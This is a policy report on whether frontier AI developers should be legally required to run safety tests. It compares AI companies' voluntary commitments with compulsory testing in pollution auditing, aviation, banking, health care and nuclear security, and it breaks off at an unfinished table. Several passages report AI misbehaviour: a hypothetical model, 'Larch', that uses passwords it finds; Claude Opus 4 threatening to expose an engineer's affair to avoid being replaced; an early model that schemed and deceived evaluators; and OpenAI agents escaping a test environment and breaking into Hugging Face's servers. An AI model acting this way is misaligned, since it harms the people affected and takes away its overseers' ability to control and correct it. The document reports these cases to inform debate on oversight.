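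Auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Some auditors probably took no readings at all, because plants paid about $480 for an audit that cost more than that to do properly.

The scheme had safeguards like those legislators now propose for AI. Auditors needed qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificate for a false report.

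For the other half of the plants, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random
- they paid auditors a flat $900 or so from a central fund
- independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

False reports that a plant met the limit fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked in both halves of the experiment at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. The plants then cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

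The auditors still weren't fully honest. Under the new rules, 39% of their particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. A legislature that adopted pooled payment but left out the rechecks might see much less improvement.

How far this finding applies to AI depends on whether a recheck can reveal leniency. In Gujarat, an engineer could test the same chimney with the same equipment, typically about ten days after the auditor. A second AI team could repeat a test on the same version of Larch, but if it found a jailbreak that the assessor had missed, the assessor might have been lenient, unlucky or simply less skilled. AI assessors also have few clients, each paying far more than a textile mill would, so losing one would hurt more, but a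 well-known assessor has a reputation to protect. The size of the effect in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to AI. The direction is probably the same, which weakens any proposal that relies mainly on licences and conflict-of-interest rules.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a much closer parallel to a frontier AI developer's situation, because it involved complicated software, a race with a rival, and employees who knew more than the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners but lets manufacturers' own staff do much of the checking on its behalf. By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That included the plans covering MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down on a reading from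 a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had known about the danger of MCAS for years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote in 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines are based on the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

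In 2013 Boeing decided not to present MCAS as a new function, because that might have raised costs and led to more certification work and pilot training. It also didn't classify the software as critical to safety, which would have brought closer scrutiny. As with the manager who writes "low risk" about Larch, the company's own classification determined how closely anyone examined the system.

The committee blames much of this on competition with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing's managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and the company cut 2,000 hours from one part of its testing to save money. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives at Boeing who replied said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

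The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2021 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Boeing had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. But the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, and the process did not ensure enough independence for the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. An audit that checked only whether the process had been followed might well have passed the aircraft.

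The prospect of paying for a disaster did not prevent one either. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021).

This is a single case, and people study it because it went wrong. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, while the FAA was delegating work to manufacturers. So an industry can have an excellent safety record under delegation. But aviation had accident investigators, experienced inspectors and millions of flights to learn from, and frontier AI has much less of all three.

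The case also doesn't clearly support a duty to test, because Boeing ran the simulator test and got the right answer. It didn't have to pass the result on, so a duty to report might have saved more lives than a duty to run another test.

The FAA took back some control after the 737 MAX crashes. When it recertified the aircraft in 2020, it judged for itself whether the design changes met its rules, according to HSToday. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. AI evaluators also depend on the developer's staff for access and engineering help, so a developer would have plenty of opportunities to influence a compulsory test.

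## What AI companies did under voluntary testing commitments

Given their incentives, AI developers seem likely to test too little unless someone makes them test more. Their record has been mixed since 2023, when they began making promises to governments about testing. A few companies have tested heavily and published results that embarrassed them. Others have published late or hardly at all, and even the more careful companies have loosened some of their promises.

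### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would red-team their models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Fortune (2023) noted that the companies did not say who would audit them or hold them to account. The White House (2023) announced eight more signatories in September, and the White House (2024) added Apple the following July, bringing the total to sixteen.

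*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that the July version of the commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded a new model that merely matched the best one on the market. The September version set a lower threshold, the most advanced model the company itself had produced, but it could still exclude a cheaper or smaller model. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

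### Seoul and the government institutes

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some had also signed the White House promises, but the group included Mistral from France, xAI, and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to red-team for "severe and novel threats". They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework explaining this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

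Under the Seoul text, companies voluntarily committed to passing tests, but each company wrote its own thresholds and promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

Britain announced in November 2023 that leading developers would let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

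Voluntary government testing became more routine in 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results. In most cases, the American testers got past the safeguards they tested on the Claude model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that this testing began under President Biden and that the Trump administration has continued it through CAISI, the institute's successor. So a voluntary arrangement can survive a change of government, even one that ended Biden's compulsory reporting rules.

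### Thirty days at most

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second federal route. It told officials to design a framework under which a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would together choose those partners, who would get early access to help secure critical infrastructure.

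The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. A company that allowed two days would fit within the framework, as would one that never took part. The order counts the days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier than the public release that news reports often use.

The order also defines a covered model by its hacking ability. Officials were to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models passed the threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a biological virus might never be covered. The imaginary Larch is good at programming and might be covered, but the order does not require testers to look for its habit with passwords.

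An earlier draft of the executive order would have let companies share models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but rejected it hours before. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR accepts that people may dispute the 30-day length but calls a voluntary framework a workable starting point.

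The framework is hard to evaluate because the government has kept it secret. Officials met the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

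The day before, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups had written to the President asking him to publish it. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential, but wanted to see the standards and procedures. They also warned that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. When the criteria for a voluntary test are secret, the public also cannot tell whether a company took part fully or gave testers only brief access to its model.

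### The Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, deals mainly with how companies supervise themselves. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, while the White House lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

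The Accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the companies regard it as "morally binding" and that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

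The September text had no deadlines, so officials and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. Besides the deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards, Stan lists a deadline of 31 December 2026 for each company to form an internal safety team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

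None of the five dated commitments is a promise to run an adversarial test. The controls would fit Larch quite well, however, since the White House wants them to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor checking for this would have good reason to leave a password where the model could find it and see what the model did, but reading the company's documents would apparently also meet the commitment.

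### Three sets of marks

Three outside groups have tried to grade the companies on commitments like these. Their grades differ a lot, mostly because the groups measured different things.

Jennifer Wang and three co-authors turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what the 16 signatories had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

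A zero there means the researchers found no public evidence. Some of the eleven may guard their weights well without disclosing how, which would be sensible for security but bad for accountability. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, more public transparency, and more attention to supply chains, in which one company builds a model and another sells a product based on it.

In December 2025 the safety organisation SaferAI graded twelve of the safety frameworks that AI companies published after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

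The standard behind these very low marks is demanding. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the report, was also the lead author of the framework on which it is based, and the report concedes that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A fairer comparison is with what the companies have already shown to be possible. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues took the best score that any of the twelve companies achieved. A company that copied all of those practices would score 54%, three times the median.

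Companies scored particularly low on red teaming. Most scored near zero on the criteria for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. Their frameworks concentrate on a few known categories, such as hacking and biological weapons. Their defences against loss of control were also weak, and usually only described research the company hoped to do. Both weaknesses would apply to Larch's habit.

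Stelling and colleagues also found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", often attached to the most important decisions, such as whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies' staff than to outsiders trying to hold companies to their commitments. This is a problem for laws such as California's SB 53, which relies on the frameworks for that purpose.

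The third set of marks is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Experts gave nine companies US letter grades in six areas, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
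| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Meta's overall grade rose from the previous winter, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the index as evidence that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The institute campaigns for compulsory safety testing, so it would be expected to reach this conclusion. But its ranking of the companies is hard to explain by its politics alone, and SaferAI's ranking puts the same company first.

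All three exercises rely mainly on documents and disclosures, which limits what they can show. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's written commitments may not match what it does, that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could score highly for promising external red teaming but give the red team only a weekend to do it, while a company that tested very well but published nothing could rank last.

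### Late reports and short tests

Some failures show up only in particular releases. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, but did not publish its model card, the document that reports safety tests, until some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had been through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

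In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That may well have been right, since OpenAI had more capable models, but OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier. xAI released its flagship model, Grok 4, in July 2025 and published no model card until August. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI kept its promise to test but was late in keeping its promise to publish, and during the delay nobody outside the company could check that the tests had been done.

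Testing periods have also shrunk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Employees had earlier told the Washington Post that OpenAI squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into a week to meet its May 2024 launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

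Heidecke's answer is partly convincing. Programs can now run attacks in an afternoon that once took people weeks, so the number of days a test lasts is a poor measure of how thorough it is. But people still have to think of the attacks and make sense of the results. Europe's Code of Practice also treats 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most dangers.

In February 2026, OpenAI was accused of breaking SB 53 with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by a model in that class, and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI denied the allegation, saying that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.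 Such ambiguity helps the company that wrote the framework, because the company is also the first to interpret it.

### When a rival moves first

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released something dangerous. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause in a footnote.

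Such clauses are defensible because withholding help with a weapon does less good if anybody can already get the same help from a rival's model, and a careful company that loses its customers also loses its influence. But when several companies have the clause, each one that lowers its safeguards gives the others more reason to lower theirs. Suppose three developers each promise to block 99% of dangerous requests unless a rival blocks fewer. A fourth releases a model that blocks 60%. The first developer relaxes to 90%, and the other two can now point to two competitors instead of one, though all three have kept their promises. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

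In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. TIME reported that the company had abandoned its central safety pledge. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a narrower commitment to delay if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

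Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also promised to disclose more than before, with a risk report every three to six months and outside review of the reports in some circumstances.

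In effect, Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pass tests and made a stronger voluntary commitment to report. This may not be a bad exchange, because outsiders can check whether a report appeared more easily than whether a company would really have stopped. But Anthropic, which had the best marks in two of the three exercises, decided that it could not keep its strictest promise alone, and Kaplan's explanation is almost the same as the argument for a law that binds every company.

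### The OpenAI dismissals

Voluntary outside testing also depends on staff being free to talk to the testers. In October 2026, a public dispute arose at OpenAI about this freedom in the case of three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled anything, and OpenAI responded the next day.

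*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what information was involved.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on promises to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According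 to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that gives an evaluator access to unreleased models needs rules about what staff may pass on, and staff can break those rules with good intentions. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders cannot judge whether these three did. Whoever is right, an engineer who has read the news may well decide to send METR less, and the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company, but it isn't obliged to as long as the promise is voluntary.

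### Testing that no law required

Journalists mostly report disputes, so the case against compulsion is stronger than their coverage suggests. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and brought in more than 50 outside experts to attack it. It then published examples of dangerous answers an early version of the model had given. No government had asked for this, and the White House commitments came four months after the release.

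Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 is probably the best example of a company publishing evidence against its own product. In a fictional test scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of trials, it threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic also disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived so much. Anthropic trained the model further before release and added stronger safeguards to keep it from helping with biological weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. A month of very bad press followed, which a company concerned only with its image could have avoided by omitting these findings.

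The companies have also reported their own procedural failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the deadline in its own policy, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It then lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, though competitors, tested each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI itself revealed the Hugging Face break-in, as Chan reports, and METR then published a detailed account in late August.

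Some of this testing would have been hard to require by statute. No legislator in 2024 would have thought to mandate a test with a fictional affair, and if a law had penalized bad results, Anthropic's lawyers might have objected to running it. Companies that already test well could reasonably worry that a legal duty would make their best researchers spend their time on paperwork.

All of these examples, however, come from two of the three companies with the highest marks in the 2026 index. They show what a willing developer will do without a law, but provide very little evidence about how an unwilling one would behave.

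### The average company and the weakest one

The nine scores in the index average 1.27, which is about a D+. The average is not much use for judging safety, though, because someone looking for help with a weapon does not have to use an average model. Suppose eight companies' models refuse 99% of dangerous requests and the ninth refuses half. The average refusal rate is

(8 × 99% + 50%) ÷ 9 ≈ 94%

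which sounds fairly good, but the attacker simply uses the ninth.

Poor marks are less alarming for a company whose models are well behind the frontier than for a leader, since a weak model may be able to give little dangerous help. This makes Mistral's marks somewhat less worrying. There is less reassurance about xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh in the index and whose models the government considers important enough to test before release. The argument also holds only while the weaker companies stay behind.

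Companies that signed voluntary commitments have not reliably been more careful than those that didn't. Z.ai and Mistral both signed at Seoul, and both got an F for risk assessment. The White House Accord, the newest set of commitments, covers only xAI among the five lowest-scoring companies in the index. The other four are Chinese or French and never signed it. Europe's testing duty applies to any of the five that offers a model with systemic risk on the EU market, whether or not it has signed a voluntary commitment.

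## What compulsory testing achieved in banking, health care and nuclear security

Europe's duty to test AI models became enforceable only in August 2026, so there is almost no record to judge it by. Other sectors have longer records. British regulators have arranged simulated attacks on banks since 2014, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began staging mock assaults on power plants in the early 1990s. American health care has relied heavily on discretion, but in January 2025 its regulator proposed replacing much of that discretion with fixed duties, including a yearly penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a computer system).

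### Britain's attacks on live banks

In the British scheme, CBEST, hired attackers try to break into a bank's working systems while almost nobody at the bank knows about the exercise. According to the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can ask for a test as part of ordinary supervision or after an incident, or the bank can propose one itself.

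The bank hires two accredited outside companies. One works out who might attack the bank and how, and the other carries out the attack. Only a small control group of senior staff inside the bank knows about the test, and it must tell the regulator at once if the secret gets out. Afterwards the bank writes a plan for fixing the faults, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

The guide calls the regulator's approach a "request", but few banks would want to refuse their supervisor. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes the tests as mandatory and says American regulators focus instead on tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack.

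Regulators used to share the results of CBEST tests only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish a yearly review that names no firms. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) and *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describe much the same weaknesses.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
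|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords | Held in internal stores that were easy to reach | Left unprotected on shared drives and outside platforms | Kept in spreadsheets and open shared folders |
| Poorly divided networks | Too little separation within corporate networks | "Flat" networks, with development systems not walled off from live ones | Too little separation around critical systems, and between development and live ones |
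| Attacks that nobody noticed | Too little logging, or logs not kept long enough | No detection of data leaving the network | Badly tuned alarms, and weak detection of data leaving the network |

In the 13 assessments behind the 2025 review, attackers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per assessment. A tactic can be a single step, such as stealing a password or moving from one computer to the next, so the average doesn't mean 36 separate break-ins. Some steps were very simple. At some firms the helpdesk did little or nothing to check who was calling, which helped attackers who already had stolen login details.

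The reviews do not record which weaknesses the firms already knew about. Most large banks presumably prohibit keeping passwords in spreadsheets. A live attack is a good way to find staff who ignore such policies, and a bank that assessed its own risk by reading the policies would miss those staff.

Firms also grade themselves during CBEST on how well they collect and use information about likely attackers. In 2023 and 2024 they gave themselves relatively low marks for the day-to-day work of producing this intelligence. In 2025 most firms rated it their strongest area, and scores were above target in every area. The higher scores could reflect real improvement, a different group of firms or more generous marking. The grades do not cover passwords or networks, so they do not show whether those became more secure.

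It is harder to tell whether firms fixed what the attackers found, because the reviews don't count repairs, though regulators follow each firm's. The 2025 review warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and suggests that firms check whether a repair works.

CBEST may have improved the firms it tested despite three years of similar findings, because the regulators may have tested different firms each year. A bank that did badly in 2023 could have fixed its problems by 2025. The findings do suggest that the prospect of a test has not made every large firm fix basic weaknesses beforehand, even though regulators publish a list of those the attackers exploit.

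Firms show little sign of preparing specially for the test, which would be difficult when the defenders don't know about it. A bank could still benefit from hiring the same attackers each time and learning their habits. The regulators strongly encourage firms to change testers between assessments, and say they will ask firms that don't to explain why.

CBEST seems to distinguish good defences from bad ones. The 2023 review found that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated attackers. But none of the three reviews measures what the scheme itself achieved, because none compares tested firms with similar untested ones. American banks differ from British banks in too many other ways to serve as that comparison.

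### The EU's compulsory version

The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar method, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Several European authorities were developing their own tests, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025) warns that incompatible versions would duplicate work and could give inconsistent results. The European Union then made such tests compulsory for selected firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA sets out what a test must achieve and TIBER-EU explains how to run one, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), but only DORA and its technical standard are binding.

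DORA leaves some testing decisions to firms and makes some tests compulsory. Under Article 24, all but the very smallest financial firms design their own testing programmes according to risk. They must run appropriate tests every year on the systems behind their critical functions, and have procedures for fixing whatever they find. Article 26 also requires firms selected by the authorities to undergo a *threat-led penetration test* at least once every three years, though an authority can make the tests more or less frequent for a particular firm.

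The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the technical standard, says who must take the test. The default list includes:

- banks that regulators class as systemically important
- clearing houses and central securities depositories
- the largest trading venues and insurers
- payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years.

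An authority can excuse a firm on this list if its risk or importance doesn't justify a test, and can add a firm that isn't on it. So testing still depends on a judgement about risk, but the regulator makes that judgement instead of the firm.

The test itself has five main stages.

1. An outside intelligence company studies the firm's likely attackers and proposes scenarios. The firm chooses at least three, of which no more than one may be speculative.
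2. The testers write a plan of attack, which the firm's control team and the authority must both approve.
3. The testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks and report every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network.
4. The firm's defenders learn that there was a test. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, they and the testers replay it move by move.
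5. The firm sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each fault, the plan gives the root cause, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

The leg-up is useful because a strong outer defence could otherwise hide a weak inner one. AI testers switch off a model's safeguards for the same reason.

Article 27 and the technical standard set strict requirements for who may carry out the attack. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Its members must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments between them, and the testers must carry insurance against their own negligence. Firms can use their own staff if the authority approves, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. Banks that the ECB supervises directly must always use outsiders. If a firm can show that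 no fully qualified team is available, it may hire a less experienced one as long as it takes precautions.

The firm still chooses and pays its testers, as factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors. But the authority can reject the testers before the firm signs a contract, and it approves their plan. Its test managers also follow the attack throughout, so they would be watching if a tester went easy on a client.

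A bank does not have to pass the test. At the end, the authority attests in writing that the bank ran the test properly, even if its defences collapsed. The authority could refuse the attestation to a bank that repelled every attack but broke the rules of the test. The ECB can also stop a faulty test and order a new one. It does not count voluntary tests towards the three-year testing requirement, which removes one reason for a bank to test itself more often than the law requires.

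The first three-year cycle is still running, so nobody can yet judge what the legal duty has added to the voluntary tests that came before it.

### Required and "addressable" measures in health care

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, requires American hospitals, doctors and health insurers to protect electronic patient records. The rule labels many of its detailed measures either "required" or "addressable". An organisation must carry out a required measure whatever it thinks of its own risk. For an addressable measure, it must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If it decides against the measure, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that would be reasonable.

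The rule treats encryption of stored records as "addressable", so a small clinic that decided encrypting its old server would cost too much might comply by recording its reasons and locking the server in a cupboard. The clinic must still assess its risks. The rule therefore gives organisations discretion over some safeguards on condition that they first do a competent risk assessment.

When the Department of Health and Human Services audited 166 health care providers and insurers in 2016 and 2017, it found that only 14% had substantially met the duty to analyse their risks. This is stronger evidence against discretion than a list of data breaches, because even a careful hospital can suffer a breach. But risk analysis was already compulsory, so the finding also suggests that putting a duty in a rule isn't enough to make it work.

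The department's proposal of January 2025 would end the distinction and make nearly all the measures required. It would also require a scan for known weaknesses at least every six months and a penetration test at least every 12 months. The department was concerned that some organisations treated "addressable" as meaning "optional". It also pointed to the growing damage from hacking, with large breaches affecting more than 167 million people in 2023.

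Hospital and technology groups asked the government to withdraw the proposal. They objected to the short time allowed for compliance and to the cost, which the department estimated at about $9 billion in the first year. They argued that small and rural hospitals lacked the money and staff to comply. They also thought the proposal conflicted with a 2021 law that requires the department to give organisations credit for following recognised security practices. At the end of 2025 the department had neither finalised nor withdrawn the proposal.

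Cost is a stronger objection in health care than it would be in banking. DORA imposes its hardest test only on firms whose failure could hurt the financial system, whereas the HIPAA proposal would require the yearly test of both a large hospital chain and a two-doctor practice. The department also had no measured benefit to compare with the cost, so it calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it cut the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. That reduction may be reasonable to hope for, but the rule is only a proposal and so provides no evidence of what compulsory tests achieve.

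### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The NRC tests security at nuclear plants by staging mock attacks. A team carrying weapons that fire laser beams tries to reach and "destroy" a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core. Some of the plant's guards defend it in the exercise while others protect it from real intruders. The attackers' numbers, weapons and skills follow an official, mostly secret description of the threat that every plant must be able to defeat.

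According to NRC staff, the simulated attacks of the 1990s revealed significant weaknesses at nearly half the plants. The NRC had approved the security plans of all these plants, so its review of those plans had missed faults that the exercises exposed.

The NRC nevertheless cancelled the programme in 1998 to save money, then restored it after public criticism. The industry then proposed that plants run the exercises themselves while the NRC observed. The commission was preparing to try this when the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed its priorities. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to hold an exercise at each plant at least once every three years and to report to Congress every year.

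If the attackers win and the NRC finds the plant's defences inadequate, the plant must add protection immediately. This is close to a duty to pass, and much stricter than DORA's repair plan. It is practical because it is fairly clear whether the attackers reached the equipment.

However, the General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that nuclear plants had received long advance notice of the early exercises and that some had used more guards than usual. Some of the mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. A plant could therefore do well in the exercise and still be poorly defended on a normal day.

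The Department of Energy's inspector general found that a 2003 exercise at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site the department oversees in Tennessee, went wrong because guards had seen computer simulations of the planned attacks beforehand. Banks avoid this problem by not telling the defenders that a test is under way, but a surprise exercise against armed guards could get somebody killed.

The independence of the tests was also a problem. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association chose Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half the country's plants, to supply the mock attackers. The 2005 law told the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

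Plants have failed far less often since then. They have also hired more guards and built stronger barriers, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. But the official threat, the attackers, the rules of the exercise and the country's attitude to terrorism all changed in the same years, so the failure rates alone don't show how much compulsory testing contributed.

### RAND's comparison

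In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at the research organisation RAND looked for lessons on protecting frontier AI developers against theft and sabotage. They studied how American regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, electricity, health records, payment cards and government contractors make companies adopt security standards. They found that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. When one of these is weak, companies comply less and security gaps become more common.

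HIPAA's record fits this well. The law's requirement to analyse risk was clear, but most organisations could go for years without an official checking whether they had done it.

From these cases and 17 interviews, Mitch and colleagues developed four options for AI.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
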